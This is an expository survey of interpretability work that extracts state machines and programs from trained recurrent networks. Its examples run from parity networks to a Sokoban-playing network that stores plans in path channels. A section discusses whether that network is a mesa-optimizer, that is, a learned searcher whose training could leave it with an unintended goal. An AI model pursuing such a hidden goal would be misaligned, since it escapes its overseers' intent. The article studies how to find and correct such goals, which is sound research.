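Let M be the sum of the two activities and x the new input. The new activities are ReLU(M − x) and ReLU(x − M), which add up to |M − x|. Since M and x are both 0 or 1, the new sum is 1 exactly when they differ. An input of 1 therefore flips M, and an input of 0 leaves it unchanged.

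The recurrent matrix is the same as the one ARC found, after rounding, in the pair of units that keeps a running maximum. Only the input weights differ. They are 0 and +1 in ARC's pair and −1 and +1 here, so you cannot tell from W alone which of the two algorithms a network runs.

We can also recover the machine without looking at the weights. Starting from (0, 0), we feed in short sequences, record every hidden state that appears, and note where each symbol leads from it:

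| Hidden state | Output | After 0 | After 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |

This machine has three states, but the last two have the same output and the same successors, so they produce the same outputs for any future inputs. Merging them gives the two-state machine. For larger machines, a standard algorithm groups the states by output, splits any group whose members lead to different groups on the same input, and repeats until nothing splits.

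Long inputs matter because small errors can build up. Suppose training had left the four recurrent weights at 0.99 in size instead of 1. M would stay within 0.1 of the right value on all 2,046 sequences of up to ten symbols, so rounding the output would still give the right answer. But each 0 that follows a 1 would shrink M by 1%, so after 69 zeros M would fall below 0.5 and the answer would be wrong.

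If the network were a finite-state machine, comparing it with the program on short sequences could show whether the two always agree. Two machines with m and n states that agree on every sequence of up to m + n − 2 symbols agree on all sequences. This theorem does not apply to the network with weights of 0.99, because its hidden states keep drifting instead of repeating.

### Machines extracted from activity

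In *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020) trained networks whose states do repeat. The tasks were nine regular languages (sets of strings that a finite-state machine can recognise) and the digit-by-digit addition of two numbers in base 2 and base 4. Each network had 20 tanh units, a penalty on large weights, and noise added to the input of every active unit.

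The noise pushed the units to extreme values, where the tanh curve is almost flat, so noise has little effect. At an input of 3, for example, an error of 0.1 shrinks to about 0.001 in the output. After training, a few units in each network were always close to +1 or −1, and the rest stayed near zero.

In the base-4 addition network, six units were active. A plot of W showed that, of these, only unit 14 sent output back to the recurrent layer. Oliva and Lago-Fernández conclude that unit 14 "presumably" codes the carry, but the evidence is stronger than that word suggests. The network added without errors, which requires the carry, and no other unit could pass it to the next step. A unit with two values is enough to hold it, because the largest possible sum at one step is 3 + 3 + 1 = 7, so the carry is always 0 or 1.

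For the regular languages, the machines came from activity. One language allows no odd run of b's after an odd run of a's. The hidden states of the network that learned it formed eight tight clusters, and each input symbol sent every point in one cluster to the same next cluster. Oliva and Lago-Fernández wrote down these transitions and merged the equivalent clusters, which left five states:

| State | What has happened so far | Accepted | After a | After b |
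|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No odd run of a's is pending | Yes | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | The string ends in an odd run of a's | Yes | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | An odd run of b's follows an odd run of a's | No | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | An even run of b's follows an odd run of a's | Yes | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | The string has broken the rule for good | No | 5 | 5 |

Three of the eight clusters were copies of state 1 and two were copies of state 5. The result is the smallest machine that recognises the language, and the same was true for all the other problems.

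Critics of such extractions object that the researcher, not the network, divides a continuous space into states. Oliva and Lago-Fernández answered this by testing whether the clusters are stable. When they pushed the hidden state out of a cluster, it returned to the expected clusters within a few steps. They also trained 20 networks per problem on strings of at most 100 symbols. For two of the languages, they report that accuracy stayed at 100% on strings of a million symbols. An LSTM trained on the language in the table started to fail at about 300,000 symbols, thousands of times the training length, so testing only up to 100,000 symbols would not have shown a difference between it and their networks.

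### From fitting short sequences to a general rule

The training loss does not penalise a network for failing on sequences longer than those it trains on. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (van Rossem and Saxe, 2025) studies how a rule that holds at any length can still emerge. Van Rossem and Saxe trained a network of 100 ReLU units on every parity sequence of up to ten symbols and extracted a machine from its hidden states after each pass through the data.

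The machine started small, with random outputs, because the initial weights were small. It then grew into a complete tree with a separate state for each sequence. This tree fits the training data perfectly but has no rule for the eleventh symbol. As the training loss reached zero, states began to merge, until every transition led to an existing state. At that point the error dropped for sequences of all lengths at once, and it stayed at zero in tests with up to 10,000 symbols.

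The proposed reason for the merging is that outputs vary smoothly with the hidden state. Suppose two sequences should receive the same answers from now on, and the network already answers correctly after one of them. Moving the other's hidden state closer then improves its answers too, so gradient descent can reduce the loss by bringing the two together. From a simplified model of two nearby hidden states, van Rossem and Saxe derived that they merge only if they require the same outputs after every continuation in the data, and if roughly

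```
C < N · G^(n - m)
```

Here N is the number of continuations in the training data, n is the length of the shortest continuation, m is the length of the shorter of the two sequences, and C is an unknown constant. One step of the initial network multiplies the distance between hidden states by G, which is below 1 when the weights start small. If G is 0.8, adding one symbol to both sequences raises the right-hand side by 25%. Merging should therefore need enough data, small initial weights and long enough sequences.

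The experiments fit these predictions. All 103,460 pairs of hidden states that merged required the same future outputs. Accuracy on sequences of 100 symbols jumped from chance to 100% as the training set grew or the initial weights shrank. Networks on both sides of that jump had learned their training data, so only longer sequences could distinguish the trees from the rule.

States for short sequences often failed to merge, so the final machine had far more than two states. Merging the equivalent ones reduced it to the two-state machine above. van Rossem and Saxe argue that the two machines must be equivalent if the training data include all sequences up to a length equal to the number of states the task needs. This condition is not sufficient in general, because a learned machine with many extra states can match the correct one on short sequences and differ on longer ones. By the theorem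 above, training on all sequences of up to ten symbols would guarantee equivalence only for a learned machine with at most ten states, so the tests on much longer sequences were worth doing.

Van Rossem and Saxe base their whole analysis on the network's activity. They call a network's parameters a "complete but poor representation" of it, partly because reordering the units changes the parameters but not the algorithm. Their machine describes the steps the network takes but does not identify which connections carry out each step.

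### From a trained network to Python code

In *Opening the AI Black Box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automated the whole process, from training a network to writing a program. Their method, MIPS, uses the network's weights and activity. Their recurrent networks are more flexible than the ones described so far because one small feedforward network computes the new hidden state and another computes the output.

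MIPS searches for the smallest network that performs the task without errors on a test set of 65,536 samples. It trains networks of each size from five random starting points.

If the hidden state updates linearly, many different weight matrices give the same outputs, as in the linear networks discussed earlier. MIPS picks one with as few interactions between hidden units as possible. It then removes unnecessary biases and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number to that number.

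For a network that outputs the sum of the last five numbers, the simplified recurrent matrix is

```
0  0  0  0  0
1  0  0  0  0
0  1  0  0  0
0  0  1  0  0
0  0  0  1  0
```

The first unit receives the new number and every other unit copies its neighbour's previous value, so the five units hold the last five numbers and the output adds them up. Without simplification, the program MIPS produced for the same network was correct but nearly unreadable. One line combined five variables and the constant 480.

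To find discrete states, MIPS runs the network and collects its hidden states. If they form a grid, it converts them to whole numbers. For example, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 differ by multiples of 1.5, so they become 1, 2, 4 and 5, with an offset of 0.2. If the states form 2, 4 or 8 clusters, MIPS treats them as one, two or three bits. It tries every way of assigning bits to clusters (24 ways for two bits) and keeps the one that leads to the shortest program. Choosing the shortest program can make the code look tidier than the network, but every assignment describes the same transitions.

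**Writing the code.** The discrete states turn the network into lookup tables. MIPS searches for short formulas that reproduce them and inserts these into a Python loop. For binary addition it found

```
new output = carry XOR bit_1 XOR bit_2
new carry  = 1 if carry + bit_1 + bit_2 > 1, otherwise 0
```

This is the textbook ripple-carry adder. Michaud and colleagues then used a verification tool to prove that the program correctly adds binary numbers of any length. The proof covers the program but not the network, which could drift on long inputs, as the parity network with weights of 0.99 does.

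MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, including streaming parity. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 from examples of inputs and outputs. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The benchmark included only tasks that the recurrent networks had learned perfectly, so MIPS's 30 failures come from the extraction. In some of these, noise put a few wrong entries into the lookup table, and no simple formula fitted it. In others, such as finding the most frequent number, the network stored continuous quantities instead of discrete ones. MIPS also failed on the running maximum, which ARC derived by hand in a different network.

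A task counted as solved if the program performed it perfectly, whether or not the program worked the way the network did. The networks also made no errors on their test sets, so there were no mistakes to compare.

Later work has mostly studied transformers. *Weights to Code* (2026) extracts readable programs from a transformer built for that purpose. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) studies transformers that were each trained on a single synthetic task, and finds that those that can handle longer inputs than they were trained on often contain simple programs in RASP, a language for describing what transformers compute. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) converts a one-layer transformer into an exactly equivalent recurrent network, then approximates that network with a state machine whose transitions have numerical weights.

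*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) examines networks trained on modular addition. The networks' weights contain a few patterns built from a small set of wave frequencies, and changing the weights confirmed that accuracy depends on these frequencies. Because this solution represents numbers as waves, a search for bits or a grid of whole numbers could easily miss it.

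### Language models that read weights as text

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, November 2026) reported that a general-purpose language model can tell what a small network was trained to do from its raw weights. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read the 17,253 weights of a game-playing network as text, without any tools, and identified the game as Breakout with 99% confidence. None of the networks that language models have read as text in this line of work so far is recurrent, but the results bear on how far anyone can trust such a reading.

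Naming a game is a much weaker result than describing how a network plays it. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, points out that this evidence consisted of four games and three shapes drawn by image generators. The prompts for the games also labelled each input by role, such as agent or obstacle, so large agent weights along the bottom row would suggest a paddle, and therefore Breakout. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) is a broader benchmark with ten reading tasks in which running the network was forbidden. GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.928 out of 1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.744.

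A language model can correctly name the dataset a network was trained on because it is familiar with public datasets, rather than from reading the weights. To separate the two, Ahmed (2026) trained image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters on five datasets in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*. Claude Opus 5.5 received all the weights as text, rounded to three decimals, without tools, dataset names or class names. It correctly named CIFAR-10, a well-known collection of images in ten classes, for both networks trained on it, with about 90% confidence. It had found a real pattern in the output weights that separates the four vehicle classes from the six animal classes.

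Ahmed then reordered the outputs of one network, which changes the labels' positions but not the network's accuracy. The model located the vehicle group at its new positions but interpreted the classes as if they were still in the standard order. Its interpretations of all nine class pairs were wrong, and it mistook automobile and truck for deer and horse. When Ahmed shuffled the weights within each array, which destroyed the network's accuracy, the model's answer was still CIFAR-10, now with 45% confidence. It also described a satellite-image classifier with 99.57% accuracy as a classifier of animal photos, and labelled the output for trees "frog".

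The model's arithmetic was mostly correct, but the meanings it assigned came largely from datasets it already knew. The study ran most conditions only once, and tracing 125,000 weights without a calculator may be impossible for any reader, so the results do not show that a model with tools would fail in the same way.

In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in networks they had trained on new games. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, Astra located all nine holes and named the game in every run. But it said the player collects moles by stepping on them, when the player actually hits them by choosing the "do nothing" action. A heat map of the first layer's weights also shows where the holes are, but it gives no more information about the actions than Astra did.

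The same study included a much stricter test, in which the reading had to be a working program. Astra had earlier written a Breakout network directly, by setting 815 of its 20,486 weights to non-zero values. Goworek and colleagues gave the weights and the game's source code to Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, working separately, and asked each for an equivalent Python program. The models could do calculations on the weights but could not run the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

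According to both programs, two units track the direction of the ball, four predict the column where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there. The network ignores the bricks. This match is much better evidence than a correct name, but the network was unusually easy to read. Its units act as on/off switches because its weights reach sizes in the hundreds. By contrast, a network trained on the same game uses nearly all its weights, and their typical size is 0.08.

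### What agreement leaves open

High overall agreement can be almost no evidence that a program works the same way as the network. Suppose the network and an unrelated program each answer 95% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and make their errors independently. They will agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the questions because both are usually right. Out of 1,000 questions, the network gets 50 wrong, and the program would share only two or three of those mistakes by chance. A program that follows the same steps as the network should share nearly all of them. ARC's 22-unit design could not share that many, because it makes far fewer errors than the trained network.

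Even when a program makes the same mistakes as the network, those mistakes need to be compared with another method's, since some questions are hard for any method. In Goworek and colleagues' results, Breakout networks written by three other models scored 336, 14 and 1, while Astra's averaged about 500. The programs recovered from the three weaker networks matched every move tested, "flaws included". This is convincing because a sensible Breakout program written from the rules would not have reproduced the network that scored 1.

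Unusual inputs are informative because mechanisms that agree on ordinary inputs often fail differently. The program recovered from Claude Opus 5.5's Breakout network is exact only for positions that can occur in a game, because the network's decision units have weights of ±3, which are too small to switch the units fully on or off for every conceivable board. The programs recovered from Astra's network also match it on impossible boards.

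Recovering a program from weights instead of activity can reveal failures that the recorded activity doesn't show. In the parity network with weights of 0.99, the hidden states for sequences of up to ten symbols form tight clusters, so a researcher who recorded only those states would extract the two-state machine and expect it to work for sequences of any length. Someone who read the weights would see that M shrinks by 1% with each 0 and could predict the failure after 69 zeros. When the algebra permits, comparing formulas can cover all inputs at once, as Zucchet and colleagues did for a single step by comparing polynomials.

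A program can match the network on every possible input and still use a different mechanism. For example, one program for parity flips a bit whenever it reads a 1, and another counts the ones and outputs the remainder after division by two. They give the same answer for every sequence, but networks that run them have different hidden states. After the sequence 11, a network that counts holds a 2, while a network that flips a bit is back in a state equivalent to its starting state. The two-unit network above returns exactly to (0, 0).

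## Reading the plan-making weights of a Sokoban-playing network

Most of the networks that researchers have turned into programs solve tasks that a person could code in a few lines. Sokoban is much harder. In this puzzle game, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player can push only one box at a time and can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and a single push can make a level unsolvable. In general, the game is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable (polynomial) amount of memory.

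In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI worked out much of the algorithm in a recurrent network that plays Sokoban. The network has about 1.29 million parameters, roughly 3,000 times as many as the largest network ARC tried to derive by hand.

The network trained on 10 × 10 levels with four boxes and four targets. It received a reward of 1 for each box it put on a target and 10 for finishing the level. It lost 1 for moving a box off a target and 0.1 for every step. Training used *model-free* reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to increase the reward without giving the network the rules of the game or a search procedure. After two billion steps, the network solved 99% of ordinary test levels, 77% of medium ones and 43% of hard ones.

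### Kernels in place of a weight matrix

The network follows a three-layer design that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Before each move, it runs through all three layers three times, and the output of the last layer feeds back into the first. Each layer's hidden state has 32 *channels*. A channel is a grid of numbers, one for each of the board's 100 squares, so the three layers' 96 channels contain 9,600 numbers.

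The network is *convolutional*, which means that one channel affects another through a small table of weights, called a *kernel*, that is the same for every square. Here the kernels are 3 × 3. To update a square, the network multiplies the values on that square and its eight neighbours by the nine weights and adds up the results. For example, these two kernels move a pattern by one square:

```
moves a pattern right      moves a pattern left

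0  0  0                    0  0  0
1  0  0                    0  0  1
0  0  0                    0  0  0
```

With the left kernel, every square takes the value of the square to its left.

An ordinary recurrent matrix for one layer would have 3,200 rows and columns, or about ten million entries. Each pair of channels would occupy a 100 × 100 block, which a kernel fills with only nine different weights and many zeros. We can therefore replace the matrix with a 32 × 32 table of kernels, where the kernel in row i and column j describes how channel j affects channel i. The architecture fixes these blocks in advance, so we don't have to find them by sorting. The difficult part is working out what each channel represents.

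The signs of the weights are harder to interpret than in a ReLU network. Each layer is a convolutional version of an LSTM and computes four weighted sums, or gates, which it combines as follows:

```
c_t = f ⊙ c_(t-1) + i ⊙ j
h_t = o ⊙ tanh(c_t)
```

Taufeeque and colleagues replaced parts of this calculation with their average values to find out which parts they could ignore. Replacing the old cell state c at the start of each step reduced performance by 21%, and replacing the gate f reduced it by 3%. Replacing i, j, o or h left the network unable to solve any level, so they concentrated on the product of i, j and o. Two negative values in a product make a positive one, so a positive weight need not be excitatory. For instance, one channel for downward box moves is negative wherever a box will move down, yet positive weights from it into i and o make the matching channel for the agent positive.

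Many channels are also offset from the board by a square or two. The researchers had to measure and correct these offsets before they could interpret the kernels.

### What probes had already found

Earlier studies looked for plans in the hidden state with *probes*, simple classifiers that predict something from a network's activity. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes on a separate network of the same design. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would step onto it later and from which side, and another predicted whether a box would leave it and in which direction. Both were far more accurate than probes given only the board.

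Across the whole board, the predicted moves formed connected paths from boxes to targets. These paths seemed to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, as in *bidirectional search*. Bush and colleagues added the probes' weight vectors to the hidden state to make the network take a longer route than it normally would. Depending on the layer, this worked in 90–99% of cases for the agent's route and 56–81% for a box's route. Random vectors of similar length worked in at most 34% of cases on average.

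*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studied the same network as the 2025 paper. Its probe predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. Showing the network the first position for six extra steps before it moved raised the share of medium levels it solved from 76.6% to 81.3%, and the plans the probe found became longer and more accurate. Without the extra steps, the network sometimes walked in a circle before touching a box. The extra steps removed about three quarters of these early circles, so the network was probably circling to gain time for planning.

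These studies found plans in the network's activity but did not identify the weights that produce them. Identifying the weights seems to be harder for AI systems too. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave groups of AI agents a trained Sokoban network but no web access. The researchers had divided Bush and colleagues' results into 11 findings, and the agents rediscovered 8.33 of them on average. The agents did best on the findings from probes and missed the bidirectional planning.

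### Channels that store future moves

Taufeeque and colleagues examined the activity of all 96 channels and sorted them into groups:

| Group | Channels | What the activity represents |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Squares from which a box will move in one particular direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | The same for the agent |
| Combined paths | 29 | Future moves in two or more directions |
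| Next action | 8 | The agent's next move |
| Entities | 8 | Mostly the positions of targets, sometimes of boxes or the agent |
| No label | 21 | Unknown |

The first three groups are the 59 *path channels*. If a box-right channel is active on a square, a box on that square will go right. A plan is a chain of such squares, each pointing to the next.

Two boxes may need to cross the same square in different directions at different times. The network handles this with short-term channels, which cover roughly the next ten steps, and long-term channels, which cover steps 10 to 50. Suppose one box will cross a square moving right and another will later cross it moving down. At first, the downward move appears only in a long-term channel, because the short-term channel for "right" inhibits the one for "down". Once the first box has passed, the inhibition stops and the downward move enters the short-term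 channel for "down".

To check the labels, the researchers predicted each channel's activity from the current board and the network's later moves. For box-movement channels, the predictions had an average correlation of 66% with the activity, compared with 21% for predictions from the board alone. These channels therefore contain information about the future that is not visible in the level.

### How the weights build a path

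The network's first layers, which process the image of the board, are linear, so the researchers could multiply them with the next set of weights to get a single 9 × 9 kernel from the image to each gate. Several of these kernels detect a box, the agent or a target a few squares away and activate the squares in between. This creates short path segments leading away from boxes and towards targets.

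Recurrent kernels then lengthen the pieces. The two kernels shown above are idealised versions of the kernels from a box-right channel to a box-right channel. The first extends a path to the right, in the direction the box will travel. The second extends it to the left, so a path that ends at a target grows backwards to the squares the box could have come from.

Other kernels add turns. A box that moves right from one square arrives at the next, where the agent could push it down. Activity in a box-right channel therefore spreads to a box-down channel one square further right, and the same relation works backwards. The weights for turns are smaller than those for straight lines, so paths mostly turn where they can't continue straight. The researchers call these kernels a *transition model*, a representation of how each move changes the position. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*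 (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2026), the version published at a machine learning conference, describes them more plainly as encoding changes in position.

These kernels alone would extend paths past targets and into walls. Signals from the image and from the target channels prevent this by subtracting activity at those squares.

A path grows by about one square each time the activity passes through a kernel, so a network with fewer layers should extend its plans less per step and need more steps to complete them. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) found this pattern in Sokoban agents of different depths. A four-layer agent's plans were more complete at first, but a two-layer agent's plans caught up over the next few steps.

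**Removing dead ends.** The extension kernels also spread negative values, which erase a path. The researchers traced this on a 20 × 20 level. The path growing backwards from the target reached a fork and continued straight, because the weights for straight lines are larger, then turned and ran into a wall. The wall produced a strong negative value, which travelled back along the path and weakened it at the fork. The other branch then became active and met the path coming from the box.

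When the researchers made the negative values at the wall positive, the network kept the dead end and planned a route through the wall. They repeated the test on 512 levels, choosing moments when a square had lost more than half its activity just after a neighbouring square turned negative. Making the neighbour positive prevented the loss in 85% of cases for long-term channels but only 49% for short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to short-term channels also becoming negative for other reasons, such as competition between directions. They did not filter out those cases, so the evidence for this kind of pruning is much stronger for long-term channels.

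### A level with two equally good routes

The researchers built a level where a box could reach its target by two equally good routes. In a small open area, the choice looks like this, where each arrow is a stored move and T is the target:

```
down, then right           right, then down

v  .  .  .                 >  >  >  v
v  .  .  .                 .  .  .  v
>  >  >  T                 .  .  .  T
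```

The routes conflict on the box's square in the top left corner, where one goes "down" and the other "right". By the second pass through the layers, the beginnings of both routes are visible and the two directions are about equally active on that square. The extension kernels then lengthen both routes from both ends. On the sixth pass, "down" becomes dominant on the box's square and "right" fades.

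The winner emerges through the same pattern of signs as in the four-unit winner-takes-all network. On each square, every short-term direction excites itself and inhibits the others. After training, the average weights were about +0.5 and −0.2. If we ignore the gates and all other inputs, an activity of 1 for "down" and 0.9 for "right" becomes

```
down     0.5 × 1   - 0.2 × 0.9  =  0.32
right    0.5 × 0.9 - 0.2 × 1    =  0.25
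```

The ratio between the two rises from 1.1 to 1.3, then to 1.8 and 5 over the next two rounds. In the real network, other inputs keep the winner active. "Down" wins the tie because it excites itself slightly more strongly than "right" does. The choice therefore comes from a small irregularity in the weights, not from the level.

When the researchers set the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, both routes stayed active, which is the specific failure that the reading predicts. However, they showed this on a level they had built for the purpose, and they give no success rate over many levels.

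Measurements of the same weights at earlier points in training showed no inhibition between directions during the first ten million steps. The inhibition was fully in place by 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through training. The pattern was therefore not present in the starting weights, a possibility that the studies of sorted decision networks mostly did not rule out.

### Removing and rewriting the stored moves

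If the path channels store the plan, the network should depend more on their memory than on the memory of other channels. The researchers tested this by recalculating chosen channels from the previous image alone, as if the network had just started. This removes the information stored in the channels but keeps what they can compute immediately, so it is less likely to put the network into an abnormal state than setting the channels to zero.

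| Channels without their stored state | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |
| 37 random path channels | 41.3% |

The last row matters most because it compares equal numbers of channels. Removing the memory of 37 path channels did about four times as much harm as removing that of the 37 others. But removing the others' memory still caused a loss of 10.5%, so some useful memory lies outside the path channels.

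The researchers also changed channel activity to make the agent choose a move other than the one it was about to make. They counted an attempt as successful if they could get the agent to make at least one alternative move.

| What they changed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels | 99–100% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
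| Box movement, using the earlier probe | 82.5% |
| Agent movement, using the earlier probe | 20.7% |

The nearly perfect score in the first row is weak evidence of planning, because those channels pass the chosen move almost directly to the output. The box-movement channels are better evidence, although they outperform the probe only slightly. The channels for the agent's own moves clearly outperform the probe. Their score is low, at 53.2%, partly because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves when it was.

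The probe scores are also best-case figures. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues averaged over all alternative moves and found that the box probe succeeded in 49.3% of cases and the agent probe in 7.1%. Many failures involved moves that would have left a box stuck against a wall, which the network tended not to make even when the probe's weights pushed it toward them.

### Paths that are too long for the trained weights

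The network can play on larger boards if a small probe replaces its output layers, because it applies the same kernels to every square. But it fails when paths become very long. It solved the dead-end level at 20 × 20 but not at 30 × 30 or 40 × 40, where the plan faded after 10–15 squares.

The kernels suggest that the cause is activity fading as a path is extended, and that larger weights could remedy it. If each extension keeps 80% of the activity, only 3.5% is left after 15 squares. Making the weights 20% larger raises the share kept at each extension to 96%, which leaves 54% after 15 squares. If the weights are 40% larger, the activity grows by 12% per square until the activation functions limit it, and paths that should fade can persist.

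The paper's main text says the network solved the 40 × 40 level with a factor of 1.4, but its appendix gives the factor as 1.2 and shows the network failing at 1.4. At 1.4, the plan got stuck in a loop, the network could not backtrack, and activity elsewhere on the board changed chaotically. With a factor of 1.2, the network also solved zigzag corridors on boards of up to 25 × 25, compared with 15 × 15 before.

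This is good evidence for the extension mechanism because the researchers used it to repair a failure. The evidence is not entirely specific to that mechanism, though, because they scaled all the kernels that update the hidden state, including those for turns, competition and unlabelled channels. Scaling only the path-channel kernels did not work as well.

### The same structures in four more networks

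The researchers trained four more networks from different random starting weights and labelled their channels automatically, by how well each predicted future moves. On the original network, the automatic labels agreed only moderately with the hand-assigned ones. Each new network had 28 to 36 channels labelled as predicting future moves, including two to five long-term ones. The averaged kernels extended paths forwards and backwards in all four networks, and most showed clear inhibition between directions.

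The original account therefore does not depend on one unusual training run, but the comparison covered only activity and averaged weights. Nobody reported repeating the lesions or the steering in the new networks, and all of them had the same architecture and learned the same game.

Averaging also hides a lot of variation. Taufeeque and colleagues displayed the individual kernels between box-down channels in the original network and noted that most did not show the ideal extension pattern, so someone who looked at a single kernel would often fail to recognise its role. The pattern can still be real, because several channels represent each direction and their effects add up.

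### What the account leaves out

Taufeeque and colleagues say they have partially reverse-engineered the network. They can't explain how the network decides to switch from one box to another and back to save steps. Slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, or moving the agent by one square, sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason. Paths also tend to grow towards nearby boxes and targets instead of in every direction, and no known kernel accounts for this.

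The 21 unlabelled channels may be important. The paper's main text says they sometimes matter and seem to play a larger part on difficult levels, though one table describes them as "not very useful". Their activity correlated 40% with predictions that included future moves and 16% with predictions from the board alone. The 40% is not far below the 48% for the combined path channels, so some of the unlabelled channels probably carry part of the plan in a form the researchers did not recognise.

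The account has also not become a program that plays Sokoban, so its mistakes can't be compared with the network's.

### Is the network a mesa-optimizer?

A *mesa-optimizer* is a learned system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term in 2019 because they were concerned that training might produce such a system with a goal its designers didn't intend. *Pacing outside the box*, a 2024 post by the FAR.AI researchers, called the Sokoban network a mesa-optimizer, mainly because it solved more levels when it had more time. The 2025 paper makes the same claim with evidence from the weights.

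In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues had defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. By that definition they concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search. They could not find a value for each plan in the network's activity, and the number of extra steps it needed was unrelated to how many positions a standard search algorithm examined.

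The later analysis answers part of this. In the level with two routes, the network develops alternatives side by side, and inhibition between directions selects one. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the path channels themselves contain the missing values, since stronger paths survive and weaker ones disappear. A probe for one separate number per plan could easily have missed them.

The researchers also found that these values differ from the training reward, which penalises every step and so should make a shorter path worth more. In one experiment, they wrote two unfinished paths into the hidden state, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. When the longer path was instead three squares short, the network chose the shorter one. The network therefore favours whichever path connects first and most strongly. In normal play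 this is usually also the shortest path, because paths grow at about the same speed, so the mismatch is harmless.

A sceptic can reply that the network doesn't need to evaluate outcomes to select the first complete path. A path's activity depends on how straight it is and whether it hits a wall, and nothing in the account shows the network comparing the positions two plans would lead to. The network treats each box separately and has no single representation of a future board. In their own conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues cautiously call the values "sort of a value function" but call the network a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer".

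This objection is stronger against the word "value" than against "search". Breadth-first search, a textbook method for finding shortest paths, is a search even though it accepts the first complete path it finds. The Sokoban network extends several paths, abandons dead ends and keeps one route, so calling this a search seems fair.

A commenter on the 2024 post asked whether the extra time might just let the network process the current board more thoroughly, like a deeper network without recurrence. The kernels make the distinction between such processing and planning less clear, because each extra pass repeats the same convolution, which extends and prunes paths. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without recurrence, so recurrence does not seem to separate planning from ordinary processing.

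The network's narrow range of goals is a more serious limitation. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a post about an earlier FAR.AI network, calls a network that can connect any two points in a maze "technically a learned optimizer" but of little use for studying more capable optimizers. The Sokoban network handles a much harder game, but its goal of moving boxes to targets is built into the same kernels that draw the paths. Making it plan towards an empty square by editing only its target channels would be better evidence of a goal that can be found and changed separately from the planning.

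Taufeeque and colleagues hope that similar work could one day help researchers find and correct the goals of language-model agents, if those agents search internally. This is unusually easy in Sokoban because every channel is a map of the board, so a plan appears as a line of active squares from a box to a target. A language model has no such map, so researchers would first have to find out what its possible moves and goals are.

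## Different weights with the same function

Taufeeque and colleagues found similar kernels in four more Sokoban networks, but two networks can give the same outputs with very different weights. How different the weights can be depends on the activation function and on how much of the behaviour has to match.

Albertini and Sontag proved that a typical tanh network's responses to all possible inputs determine its weights, up to reordering the units and flipping their signs. In *Functional vs. parametric equivalence of ReLU networks*, Phuong and Lampert proved a weaker result for feedforward ReLU networks whose layers never get wider. They showed that every such architecture has at least one network whose function determines its weights up to reordering and rescaling. A linear network's outputs constrain its weights far less, and its recurrent matrix can contain conspicuous patterns that don't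 affect those outputs.

### Patterns with no effect on the output

The linear network that Ger and Barak analysed has a single recurrent pattern and four weight vectors. The vector m feeds in the input, u and v form the recurrent matrix, and z produces the output. Four vectors have ten overlaps, counting each vector's overlap with itself, which is its average squared entry. As described earlier, only four affect what the network computes, namely the overlaps of v and z with each of u and m. Ger and Barak call the other six "loss-invisible". They are the overlap of m with u, the overlap of z with v, and each vector's overlap with itself.

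A network of four units shows how misleading an invisible overlap can be. Let every entry of m, v and z be 1, and compare two choices of u:

```
u = (0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8)     u = (2.8, -1.2, 2.8, -1.2)

+0.2 +0.2 +0.2 +0.2          +0.7 +0.7 +0.7 +0.7
+0.2 +0.2 +0.2 +0.2          -0.3 -0.3 -0.3 -0.3
+0.2 +0.2 +0.2 +0.2          +0.7 +0.7 +0.7 +0.7
+0.2 +0.2 +0.2 +0.2          -0.3 -0.3 -0.3 -0.3
```

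The two networks give identical outputs for every input, because v and z only average the activity of all four units and u averages 0.8 in both networks. The outputs match even though the right matrix looks like a circuit that favours one group of units over the other, with every unit exciting units 1 and 3 and inhibiting units 2 and 4.

Lesioning the right-hand network by setting its negative entries to zero raises the overlap of v and u from 0.8 to 1.4, so activity grows without limit. This would show that the network depends on its inhibition, but not that the function requires inhibition, since the left-hand network performs the same function without any.

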